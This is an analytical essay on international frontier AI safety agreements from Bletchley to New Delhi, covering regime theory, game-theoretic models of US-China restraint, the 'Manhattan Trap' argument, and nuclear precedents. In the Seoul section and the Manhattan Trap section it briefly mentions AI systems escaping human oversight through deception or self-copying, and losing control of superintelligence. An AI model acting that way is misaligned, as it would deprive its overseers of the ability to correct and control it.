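# What drives the growth or collapse of international agreements on frontier AI safety

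## What these agreements are and how their growth can be measured

International agreements on frontier AI safety are the declarations, pledges and treaties through which governments, and sometimes companies, try to limit the dangers of the most capable AI systems. The current series began in November 2023, when Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a joint declaration. South Korea, France and India hosted the summits that followed. Over the same period, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature, and the United Nations set up a yearly meeting on AI governance. Almost none of these commitments are legally binding. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that many existing efforts rest on voluntary commitments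 or broad principles.

Whether such agreements are growing depends on the measure. The number of countries backing a summit declaration more than tripled between 2023 and 2026, but over the same years the declarations contained less and less about dangerous AI systems.

### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The UK Government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) gave the phrase its diplomatic meaning, applying it to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" and to some narrow systems that could do comparable harm. The definition covers different systems every year as models improve, so a model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it in 2026.

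Lawmakers who want a fixed threshold have usually set it in terms of compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems, or the number of calculations they perform. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for "systemic risk" at 10^25 training operations. In the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the lowest threshold ranges from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. That threshold would decide which developers (the companies that train frontier AI) an agreement covers.

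An agreement, in the broad sense, is any shared commitment that is written or publicly announced, whether or not it is binding. A treaty is an agreement that binds its parties under international law.

A regime is broader than any single document. *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982), by the political scientist Stephen Krasner, defines it as the principles, norms, rules and decision procedures around which actors' expectations converge in one area of international relations. Principles are shared beliefs about how the world works and what is right. Norms are general standards of conduct, rules are specific instructions, and decision procedures settle how the group makes its choices. Frontier AI has only some of these. The governments at Bletchley shared a belief that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm, and there is something like a norm that developers should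 test a model for dangerous abilities, but there are hardly any specific rules between states. Krasner's distinction between changes within a regime and changes of regime also matters for the summit series. New rules and procedures are changes within a regime, but when the principles and norms change, the old regime has either been replaced by a different one or ended.

Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cites a UN report that counted hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles. He adds that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most significant ones. Scholars call such a set of overlapping agreements and bodies with no clear hierarchy a regime complex.

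### Four measures of growth, four forms of decline

Breadth is how many of the actors that matter take part in an agreement. The total number of participants is a poor measure of it. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (Chatham House, 2026) notes that the United States and China hold most of the world's advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities. An agreement between those two would therefore be broader in practice than one among a hundred other countries.

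Depth is how far an agreement makes its parties act differently from how they would have acted without it. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom used depth to explain the finding that states keep most of their treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that states mostly sign treaties that require little more than they already meant to do, so a high rate of compliance may be a sign that the treaties are shallow. Depth is the hardest of the measures to observe, because nobody sees what the parties would have done otherwise.

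An agreement can be, in increasing order of legal force, a chair's summary, a political declaration, a signed but unratified treaty, or a treaty in force. Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether parties keep their commitments. It can range from a self-written report to inspectors in a data centre. These measures do not always rise together, and an informal understanding may change much more than a treaty that binds its parties to almost nothing.

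An agreement can lose depth as it gains signatures, because drafters have to set terms that the least willing signer will accept. Suppose five states would accept at most twelve, eight, eight, two and zero weeks of outside safety testing before a new model's release. No state will impose testing alone, and each has one model to release. If the text requires eight weeks, three states sign and their models get 24 weeks of testing in total. If it requires two weeks, four states sign and the total falls to eight weeks. If it includes only a statement that testing is important, all five sign and no testing takes place. But if the fifth state is home to most of the developers, the eight-week text also leaves most of the danger untouched. Negotiators may then sensibly prefer a weak text that includes that state, hoping to tighten the terms later.

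Agreements can decline in four ways. States can refuse to join, as the United States and Britain did at the Paris AI summit in 2025. They can withdraw, as the United States withdrew from the Paris climate agreement in 2020. No government appears to have formally withdrawn from an AI summit declaration, and none needs to, because these texts are non-binding and a signatory can simply stop acting on them. Agreements can also expire. The nearest AI case is the UN's yearly meeting. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) leaves its continuation to be decided at the Assembly's 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. Finally, agreements can be hollowed out, so that they still exist on paper but no longer change conduct, which counting signatures does not reveal.

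### The record since 2023

The scores below are judgements from the texts and from who stands behind them. Breadth gives most weight to the United States and China.

| Agreement | Breadth | Depth | Legal force | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | High: 28 countries and the EU, with the US and China | Low: shared account of the risks, research agenda | Political only | None |
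| Seoul Declaration and Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Medium: 10 countries and the EU (leaders), 27 and the EU (ministers); US but not China | Low to medium: plan for severe-risk thresholds | Political only | None |
| Council of Europe convention, open since September 2024 | Medium: 21 signatories, with the US but not China; one ratification | Low so far | Treaty, not in force in October 2026 | Weak: a conference of parties, not yet running |
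| Network of AI safety institutes, first meeting November 2024 | Medium: ten founding members, with the US but not China | Low to medium: joint tests, shared methods | Political only | None of members' conduct |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Medium: 58 countries on an early count, with China but not the US or UK | Low | Political only | None |
| UN Global Dialogue, created August 2025, first session July 2026 | High in numbers: 163 delegations; US opposition at the launch | Very low: discussion and a summary | Resolution creates a forum, no duties on AI | None |
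| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | High: 90 countries and two organisations, with the US and China | Very low: notes voluntary projects | Political only | None |

The Bletchley signers went furthest in describing the danger, warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and listed problems of control among the sources of risk. But they agreed only to identify the risks they had in common, build up shared evidence, and develop national policies that might differ from country to country. New Zealand added its name in October 2024.

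The group in Seoul six months later was smaller, and its texts were more specific. China signed neither of the two main texts, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources republished in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ministers gave examples of what could be a severe risk, including a model that gives meaningful help to someone building a chemical or biological weapon and a model that escapes human oversight through deception or by copying itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. This plan was the closest the summits have come to a rule, but governments adopted no such thresholds in Paris or in New Delhi a year later.

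Leaders in Seoul also wanted to link their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Scholefield and colleagues list Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada as having an institute or something similar by early 2025. The network of institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and its members have since run joint tests of models. In 2025, Britain, the United States and the network all dropped the word "safety" from these names. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February, the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, and the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December.

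A new name alone is weak evidence of hollowing out. Staff can keep running the same tests under it, and a more technical name may even protect the work when governments change. The renaming does show which word the member governments no longer wanted in the name.

### Paris and New Delhi

More countries signed in Paris than at Bletchley, but two of the most important did not. Business Standard (2025) reported that 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and that the United States and Britain refused. China signed. A year later in New Delhi, all three countries endorsed the declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported an initial count of 86 countries and two organisations; India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now lists 90 countries, the EU and the UN's agricultural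 development fund.

The text changed between Paris and New Delhi. Business Standard summarised the Paris signers' approach as human-centric, rights-based and ethical, and their priorities included better coordination of international AI governance. The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "governance", "safety", "risk", "frontier" or "human rights", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. Its endorsers mostly "take note of" or "recognize" projects that others may choose to join, including a charter on wider access to AI resources, a collection of successful uses of AI and a network of scientific institutions. A short passage on secure and trusted AI refers to industry-led voluntary measures and technical solutions, and the preamble mentions respect for national sovereignty.

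Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said in New Delhi on 20 February that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI, according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The New Delhi Declaration came out late the next day with American and Chinese endorsement, as Fortune reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The American endorsement was consistent with Kratsios's statement because the declaration contained no provisions for global governance.

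Britain's decision is harder to explain. Its government said it refused to sign in Paris because the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Britain then signed the New Delhi text, which is weaker on global governance and hardly stronger on national security. The government may have had other reasons for refusing in Paris, or it may find refusing easier when the United States also refuses. The wording of the two texts is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

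Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 26 also endorsed the New Delhi declaration (Nigeria and Türkiye are the exceptions), so the dilution can't be blamed on the newcomers alone. Nearly all the governments that had warned of catastrophic harm in 2023 later endorsed a text that doesn't mention risk. By Krasner's test, this looks like a change of principle at the summits, from a regime for containing AI's dangers to one for spreading its benefits. However, nobody has renounced the Bletchley Declaration, and governments may have moved their safety work into smaller and quieter bodies like the institutes' network. If so, the summits are a poor gauge of the regime as a whole.

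### The treaty and the UN forum

The only treaty in the record is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which is meant to keep the technology compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed in June 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Signing shows support, but a state becomes a party only when it ratifies, which usually requires domestic approval. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* showed only one by 23 October 2026, from the EU, so the convention was still not in force more than two years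 after the signing ceremony.

Portfolio borrows the phrase "expressive hard law" from the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh to describe a situation in which governments get credit for backing a binding treaty whose institutions have not yet started work. The phrase is a little unfair to the signers, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties already requires them to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, and some of the delay is due to ordinary parliamentary slowness.

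Entry into force would raise the convention's legal score but do little for its other scores. The EU, the only party to have ratified, declared that it will apply the convention to private actors through its AI Act, which it adopted in June 2024, before the convention opened for signature. Its commitment therefore mostly repeats what its own law already requires. Other signatories have some freedom in how they treat companies. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them, while Ukraine undertook only to take "other appropriate measures". The four ratifications still needed could come from Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Uruguay, so the first binding international AI treaty could take effect without binding the United States or China.

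The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance has the most participants and the lightest duties. The UN General Assembly created it and a scientific panel without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Dialogue covers only non-military AI, meets for up to two days a year, and produces a summary written by two co-chairs. More than 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries attended the first session, in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

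The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence" that the co-chairs reported. They concern AI's promise for development weighed against its risks, the gaps between countries in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation because no single government can govern AI alone. None is specific to frontier systems. The second session, in New York in May 2027, may require more, because its co-chairs must hold consultations in which governments try to agree on "common understandings" of the priorities.

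The United States let the founding resolution pass but was the only country to push back at the launch a month later, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. China strongly supported a global framework and sided with developing countries that wanted a seat at the table. Because the forum has no power to restrict anyone, China's support is weak evidence that it would accept limits on its own developers.

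### Three families of explanation

In *Theories of International Regimes* (1997), Andreas Hasenclever, Peter Mayer and Volker Rittberger distinguished three kinds of scholarly answer to questions such as why governments would sign more agreements but promise less. The first kind emphasizes power, the second interests and the third knowledge.

Power-based theorists explain agreements by how power is distributed among states. Strong states shape the rules, and every state worries that a rival will gain more than it does, even from a deal that benefits both. According to one version, hegemonic stability theory, a regime needs a dominant state to sustain it and decays when that state weakens. For AI, this implies that agreements will go only as far as the United States and China allow, and that a state with a lead will resist limits on that lead. The New Delhi text fits this view well, since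 it contained nothing that Washington had to reject. But the United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul and then refused to sign in Paris, and it was the leading AI power throughout. The distribution of power shifted too little in those months to explain the change by itself.

Interest-based theorists argue that self-interested states often fail to cooperate, even when they would benefit, because they fear being cheated. The best-known statement of this view, Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984), argues that institutions make agreements easier to reach, provide information about who keeps their word, and give each state a reputation to lose. A regime can therefore outlive the dominance of the state that built it. This theory predicts that AI agreements will deepen once the main parties see a loss they can avoid only together and can detect cheating early enough to respond. Until then,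 they will sign agreements that require little of them. The nearly empty verification column is consistent with this prediction but does not prove much. The lack of verification may have kept the agreements shallow, or they may simply contain nothing to verify.

Knowledge-based theorists ask how states come to understand their interests. Peter Haas studied networks of experts who share an understanding of what causes a problem and persuade governments to act on it. Other theorists in this group place more emphasis on states' identities and their sense of what is legitimate. On Haas's account, AI agreements should grow when scientists agree about the danger and governments believe them. Events since 2023 do not fit a simple version of this view. Governments founded testing institutes and backed an international scientific report on AI safety, so shared evidence grew while the declarations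 weakened. A defender could answer that the necessary consensus never formed. Scholefield and colleagues observe that experts still disagree about how likely or how near the loss of human control is.

### Limits of the evidence

Seven agreements in three years are too few to decide between these explanations, and they are not independent. Many of the same governments took part in most of them, later texts cite earlier ones, and a change of policy in Washington can affect several rows of the table at once. Causes that occur together are also hard to separate. In the nine months between Seoul and Paris, the United States changed presidents, the summit got a new host and a wider theme, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that startled American investors. Any of these might have contributed to the American refusal.

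The depth scores are also limited because they are based on what governments promised, and governments can do less or more than they promise. None of these agreements has openly collapsed, but this isn't reassuring, because most have never required enough of governments to make one leave. The table also omits other kinds of agreement: the arrangements that the United States and China made in 2026, the leaders' call of September 2026, and companies' pledges such as the Seoul commitments and the White House Accord. Older regimes for nuclear weapons, the ozone layer and the climate have decades of joining, cheating and quitting to examine, but they dealt with slower-moving technologies and, in the nuclear case, with weapons that governments themselves owned.

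## When restraint pays the leading states

Interest-based theorists assume that governments care only about their own countries, and ask when such governments would still agree to limit themselves. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane distinguishes cooperation from harmony. Two states are in harmony when each does as it likes and happens to help the other. They cooperate when they adjust their policies to suit each other, which they need to do only if those policies would otherwise clash. Rivalry between Washington and Beijing therefore doesn't prove that an agreement is impossible, but each will join only if it expects to do better with one than without.

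Even when restraint would pay them, the leading states may fail to agree, and Keohane uses the used-car market to explain why. A buyer who can't tell a good car from a bad one, and knows that the seller can, offers little or walks away, so some good cars go unsold. A government that hears a rival promise restraint is in the buyer's position. This is why Keohane values the information that institutions provide. Institutions also make each new deal easier to negotiate, since the rules and meeting rooms already exist. But they can do little for a very secretive government, because outsiders who can't see how it makes decisions will discount even its sincere promises.

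Later, in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), Robert Axelrod and Keohane named three factors that explain much of when states cooperate: how far their interests overlap, how much the future matters to them, and how many states are involved. Simple two-state games show how the first two work.

### Two games that look alike

Suppose each of two rival states can either hold back its most dangerous AI work or press ahead. Each then faces four possible outcomes: both hold back (C), it presses ahead alone (T, for temptation), both press ahead (R, for race), or it holds back alone (S, for sucker). Assume that each state prefers C to R and likes S least. The important question is then whether it prefers T or C.

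If T is above C, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With T=5, C=4, R=2 and S=0, a state does better by advancing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival restrains itself, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival advances. So both advance and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both restrained themselves.

If C is above T, the game is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. Each state now does best to show restraint if the other does, but still does best to race if the other races. Two selfish, rational states could therefore end up in either mutual restraint or a race.

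Belief in a shared catastrophe can turn the first game into the second without making the state any less selfish, because it changes only the state's estimate of the danger. Suppose winning alone is worth 5 if the winner keeps control of its AI and 0 if it doesn't, and d is the chance of losing control. Then T, the expected value of winning alone, is 5 × (1 − d). T drops below 4 once d passes 20%, and it is 3 when d is 40% and 1 when d is 80%.

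It still has to guess what the rival will do. If the rival restrains with probability p, restraint is worth pC + (1 − p)S and advancing is worth pT + (1 − p)R. Restraint pays when p is at least

(R − S) / ((C − T) + (R − S)).

With C=4, T=3, R=2 and S=0, that is 2/3. If T falls to 1, it is 0.4. (I.e. a graver danger makes a state willing to restrain on weaker evidence about its rival. Holding R at 2 understates this, because a dangerous race would be worth less too.)

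| Game | C | T | R | S | When restraint pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust dilemma, 40% danger | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Rival at least 67% likely to restrain |
| Trust dilemma, 80% danger | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Rival at least 40% likely to restrain |
| Prisoner's dilemma, played once | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | Never |
| Prisoner's dilemma, repeated | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | Next round counts at least a third as much as this one |

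Restraint requires both states to see the danger. If American leaders put T at 3 but Chinese leaders put it at 5, China will advance whatever the United States does, and the United States, expecting this, will race as well. A government that sees the danger but can't tell whether its rival does is not much better off than one whose rival doesn't see it.

### Repeated play, and a race that someone can win for good

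States that don't share the fear can still choose restraint if they face the same prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Suppose each state restrains until the other cheats, then races forever. A cheater gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, while an honest state keeps getting 4. Honesty serves a state at least as well as cheating if it values the next round at no less than (T − C)/(T − R) of the present one, here 1/3. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of spy satellites. Neither superpower shoots down the other's, because the other could reply in kind.

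This mechanism works only if the victim can still retaliate. Suppose instead that a single advance has some chance q of settling the contest for good, so that the cheater also collects 5 in every later round. The required weight on the future then rises to 1/(3 × (1 − q)), which is 2/3 when q is one half. Once q is above two thirds, no amount of patience is enough. Fearon makes a similar point about civil wars, where a faction that seizes the state can cripple its opponents with one betrayal, so the threat of retaliation does not protect them.

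Competition over ordinary AI models looks more like the repeated game, since a developer that falls behind in one generation can try again in the next. That competition may have a final round, however. In theory, if the players know which round is last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start. But Fearon notes that this unravelling is fragile and can disappear when the players don't know which round is last. Nobody knows when, or whether, a decisive AI system will arrive, and that uncertainty may help to sustain restraint for now, although it would do less to restrain a government convinced that the moment was close. How much time a state has to notice and respond to a rival's defection then becomes critical.

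### The Manhattan Trap

The case for racing depends on that decisive moment. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that states with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work, would have "complete dominance" over those without it. That year Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority". A commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

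*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the premises of this case but argues for the opposite conclusion. It assumes that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well-informed and put their own survival first, and it derives three dangers from these assumptions.

The first risk of racing is war. If a rival's project threatens to neutralise a country's nuclear deterrent, that country has good reason to attack the project before it is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without running this risk. The rival might not understand what is at stake, but then it isn't racing and there is no need to beat it. The project might stay secret, which they think is very unlikely at the scale required. Or the rival might choose not to attack because it thinks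 it can win, in which case the race is close and nobody has time to spare for safety. The leader's lead shrinks if spies can steal its research, but preventing theft gives rivals more reason to attack.

The second danger is loss of control. A jump in capability is decisive only if it is fast, since otherwise rivals would catch up or step in. But a fast jump also gives engineers the least time to work out how to control the system, and a system that can defeat any army would do the most harm if it escaped control. The third danger is domestic. Whoever controls such a system has the same overwhelming advantage over fellow citizens as over foreigners, so an American victory could end American democracy.

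They conclude from this that the race is a trust dilemma. Their illustrative payoffs, read in the order their argument requires, are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for advancing alone, 1 for a race and 0 for restraint alone. By the formula above, a state with those payoffs should restrain itself if it thinks its rival is even 11% likely to do the same, so they can say that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

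The 11% figure, though, depends on payoffs chosen to illustrate the argument. The required confidence depends on how the loss from advancing alone instead of restraining together compares with the loss from being left behind instead of racing. The paper's claim that this confidence falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens is therefore not quite right. With C=10, T=9, R=2 and S=−6, that gap is 8, four times as wide as in the first example, yet the state needs to be 89% sure that its rival will show restraint. A government that dreads a race can still join one if it dreads being left behind even more.

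Two rational states may still race, because in a trust dilemma racing is a rational response to a rival that you expect to race. Showing each other that they are rational is therefore not enough to guarantee restraint, although Katzke and Futerman suggest that the two states might need little more.

### Whether a winner could keep control

Katzke and Futerman's argument can favour restraint even if each of the three dangers is unlikely, as someone who favours racing may believe, because a winner has to get past all of them in turn. If the chance of failure is only 10% each time, and failure is worth 0, a victory worth 5 has an expected value of 5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 3.6. That is less than the 4 from mutual restraint.

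The third danger is the weakest part of the argument. A state that cares above all about survival has no particular reason to mind a change in who rules at home, and the few people who would control the system might see that change as a gain. China's leaders, for example, are unlikely to slow down to protect liberal democracy. Without this danger, the expected value of racing is 5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 4.05, which puts racing narrowly ahead again. With numbers this close, the choice depends on guesses that nobody can check in advance.

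Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, put the question in a form that shows which guesses matter. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and the value of both defeat and catastrophe at 0. An agreement between two powers is then stable if

(value of winning) × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (chance that the first to cheat wins) < 1.

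If winning is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, a state should keep the agreement unless it thinks cheating first gives it at least a 74% chance of victory. If winning is worth 2, that threshold drops to 56%, which makes cheating much more tempting. With winning still worth 2, raising the risk of catastrophe to a third would bring the threshold back to about 75%. Aarne and Petrie also give a level of risk above which cheating is never the better choice, but their printed formula (1 divided by the value of winning) matches their inequality only when winning is worth exactly 2. The correct level is 1 minus that fraction, which is 33% when winning is worth 1.5.

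They admit that treating defeat as equal to catastrophe is unrealistic, since most governments would rather lose to other people than have AI destroy everyone. If losing the race is less terrible than catastrophe, cheating becomes more attractive. But being cheated also becomes less terrible, which should make a nervous state more willing to take the first step.

Katzke and Futerman describe a hypothetical case in which a real danger does not stop a race. The United States believes it has a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence if it builds it. It also believes there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A state that wants only to survive would therefore race, because racing carries a 10% risk of disaster, compared with 20% for restraint. An agreement that cut the risk of China building superintelligence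 below 10% would make restraint the safer choice.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that 90% is a reasonable figure. In its economic model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling with computing power, while the cost of checking the result depends on scarce human time, so AI systems do more and more work that people can't afford to check. Using AI to check AI doesn't solve the problem if both have the same blind spots. The paper is about firms and markets, and a state with a long lead could in principle stop and use the time for checking, but a long lead is also what would most tempt rivals to attack.

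### Relative gains

The discussion so far has treated each state as caring only about its own payoff. Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that theorists like Keohane had misread the realists, the main power-based school. Realists, he argued, think states fear a rival's larger gains as well as its cheating, because the rival could later use the difference against them.

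This fear can undo a trust dilemma. Suppose a state adds to its own payoff k times its margin over its rival. Mutual restraint is still worth 4, since neither state is ahead. Advancing alone, which gives the state 3 and its rival 0, is now worth 3 + 3k, which exceeds 4 when k is greater than one third. If the danger is grave enough to reduce T, the payoff from advancing alone, to 1, k must exceed 3, so the state would have to care more than three times as much about its margin as about its own welfare. Rivalry is therefore much less likely to prevent restraint when the danger is extreme than when it is moderate.

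Duncan Snidal reached a compatible result with more general models. He found that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states, but matter much less if the underlying game is not a prisoner's dilemma, and less still with more than two competitors. Robert Powell traced the problem to the use of force, because a rival's gain is dangerous when the rival can turn it into a successful attack. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, published with Powell and Snidal, Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, and that Powell had left out other reasons for states to be sensitive to relative gains.

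Fearon's reading of the dispute is the most useful one for AI. He argues that relative gains block a deal only if the states can't promise not to exploit a future advantage and also can't divide the benefits without changing the balance between them. He found little evidence for this fear of exploitation in the trade disputes that realists had studied, where a few extra points of growth posed little military threat. The problem is worse for frontier AI because the technology an agreement would limit may itself be a source of military power, and there are two main rivals. The first condition probably holds for AI. The second depends on whether negotiators can find terms that preserve the balance.

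### The long future and the hard bargain

Negotiators have many possible agreements to choose from. A cap on training compute could be equal for both countries or proportional to what each already has, and the two governments would rank those options differently. Most games of this kind leave out that disagreement because they have a single cooperative outcome, and the only problem is reaching it. Fearon therefore models cooperation in two stages. The states first hold out against each other over which of two deals to adopt, then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma to enforce it.

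In the second stage a long future helps, as the usual theory predicts. So do quick detection and an even split. Suppose cheating brings in 2 a year, failed cooperation costs each side 1 a year, and both discount the future at 10% a year. By Fearon's formula, a deal that divides a yearly benefit of 1 equally survives even if cheating goes unnoticed for almost seven years. If the split is 80 to 20, the limit is about five, because the state with the smaller share has less to lose. (These spans are so long because nobody in the model can win outright by cheating.)

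In the first stage, a long future delays agreement. The better deal lasts longer, so states have more reason to hold out for it, and patient states mind the delay less. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 1 a year more than the worse one, and each state loses 5 a year while they argue. The average wait for agreement is one year at a 10% discount rate and two years at 5%. If each state loses only 0.5 a year, the average wait at 10% grows to ten years. These are the slowest cases his model allows, and he concedes that states might settle sooner if they could propose compromises, though bargaining theory doesn't guarantee it.

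He applies this to the early Cold War. The superpowers expected to face each other for decades, which by the usual theory should have made arms control easy once they could monitor it. Monitoring was an obstacle in the 1950s because the Soviet Union refused inspections, though reconnaissance satellites later removed part of the problem. But John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, had another reason to wait. He wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power it should not give up for little in return. When serious missile talks began, the hardest questions were which weapons to count and what levels to set.

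An American official who expects Chinese developers to run short of chips has much the same reason to hold out today. If states believed superintelligence was near, they would have less reason to haggle because they would have less time to enjoy a favourable deal, but the deal would also be harder to enforce because they would have less time to punish cheating.

Like Keohane's theory, Fearon's model implies that governments will sign vague texts when they expect they couldn't enforce anything stronger. But the summit declarations would look the same if the United States or China preferred to race. Fearon suggests distinguishing these explanations by whether leaders are working hard on ways to enforce a deep agreement, as they should be if they want one and lack only the means to enforce it. There has been almost no verification since 2023, which counts somewhat against the view that they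 want a deep agreement but can't enforce it.

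## How a lead in AI shapes what the United States and China will sign

American AI developers are ahead of Chinese ones, so a limit that delays China by a few months could eliminate the American lead. The simplest game models leave out this inequality because they give both players the same payoffs. Power-based theorists think such inequalities largely determine which rules states will accept.

### Who pays for the rules

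Hegemonic stability theory grew out of an explanation of the Great Depression. In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump was so deep and long because no country was stabilising the world economy. Britain could no longer afford to lend and buy in a crisis, and the United States could but chose not to. Later theorists argued more generally that international rules need a dominant state, or hegemon, to either bear the burden of upholding them or force others to obey them.

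Suppose a set of rules costs 10 a year to run and brings its members benefits worth 30 a year. A hegemon that gets half of those benefits will pay the whole cost, because it still gains 5, and everyone else can free-ride. If its own benefit later falls to 9, it would lose by paying alone, and the theory predicts that the rules will decay.

Keohane agreed that American dominance had helped create the post-war rules on trade, money and oil. But he thought the rules could outlast that dominance, because members who let them collapse would have to negotiate them all over again.

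Keohane's reply doesn't help much in predicting what will happen with frontier AI, which has no regime strong enough to outlast one country's dominance. But it does give the leading country a reason to hurry. If the American lead is going to shrink, Washington may never have a better chance to write rules that other countries will still follow afterwards.

Snidal objected in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985) that a small group can take the hegemon's place. In the example, suppose a rival's share of the benefits has also risen to 9. If the two states split the cost, each pays 5 and gains 4. Neither can free-ride on the other, because if one stopped paying, the other would have to spend 10 to get 9 and would stop too.

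Two states might be enough for an agreement on AI, but the example assumes that members can share the burden of the rules. A limit on frontier AI may reduce the leader's lead, and whatever the leader loses, its rival gains. The United States also had an easier task as the hegemon in trade, where it held other countries to rules that helped American firms sell abroad. A limit on AI would restrain American firms first.

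### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and by far its largest economy, yet it failed to create an international regime for atomic energy. This suggests that dominance is not enough to create one.

The American proposal began as a report by a group under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. The group wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. It reasoned that inspectors would struggle to tell a peaceful national plant from a military one, but that if no country were allowed such a plant, finding one would prove a violation.

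President Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations in June 1946, and Baruch made it stricter. Violators would face swift punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then work out controls, with the veto intact. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American approach in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan failed without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

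Each proposal put the risk on the other side. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs, and American scientists would have known how to build more even after the last one was gone. Gromyko's would have required the United States to give up its arsenal without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building one. Historians still disagree about whether better terms could have worked. Some blame Baruch's attack on the veto, while others point out that Stalin had already ordered a crash programme and was unlikely to stop it for any plan.

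In 1946 the United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons and proposed a plan to control them, which the Soviet Union rejected. People sometimes cite this as proof that a state with a monopoly won't accept limits, but it doesn't quite prove that, because the leading state wrote the plan. The monopoly let the United States propose an order of steps in which it disarmed last, and also made that order intolerable to Moscow.

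### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Twenty-two years later the same two governments did agree on a nuclear treaty, but it mainly restricted other countries' weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognises as nuclear-armed the five states that had tested a device before 1967. Every other state that joins promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return it gets access to civil nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

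West Germany was the main obstacle to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States had been planning a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and multinational crews, partly to give the West Germans a share in nuclear defence, and the Soviet Union would not sign a treaty that allowed it. President Johnson's administration let the plan lapse. In August 1967, while American troops were fighting a Soviet ally in Vietnam, the two superpowers submitted identical drafts of the treaty to the disarmament conference in Geneva.

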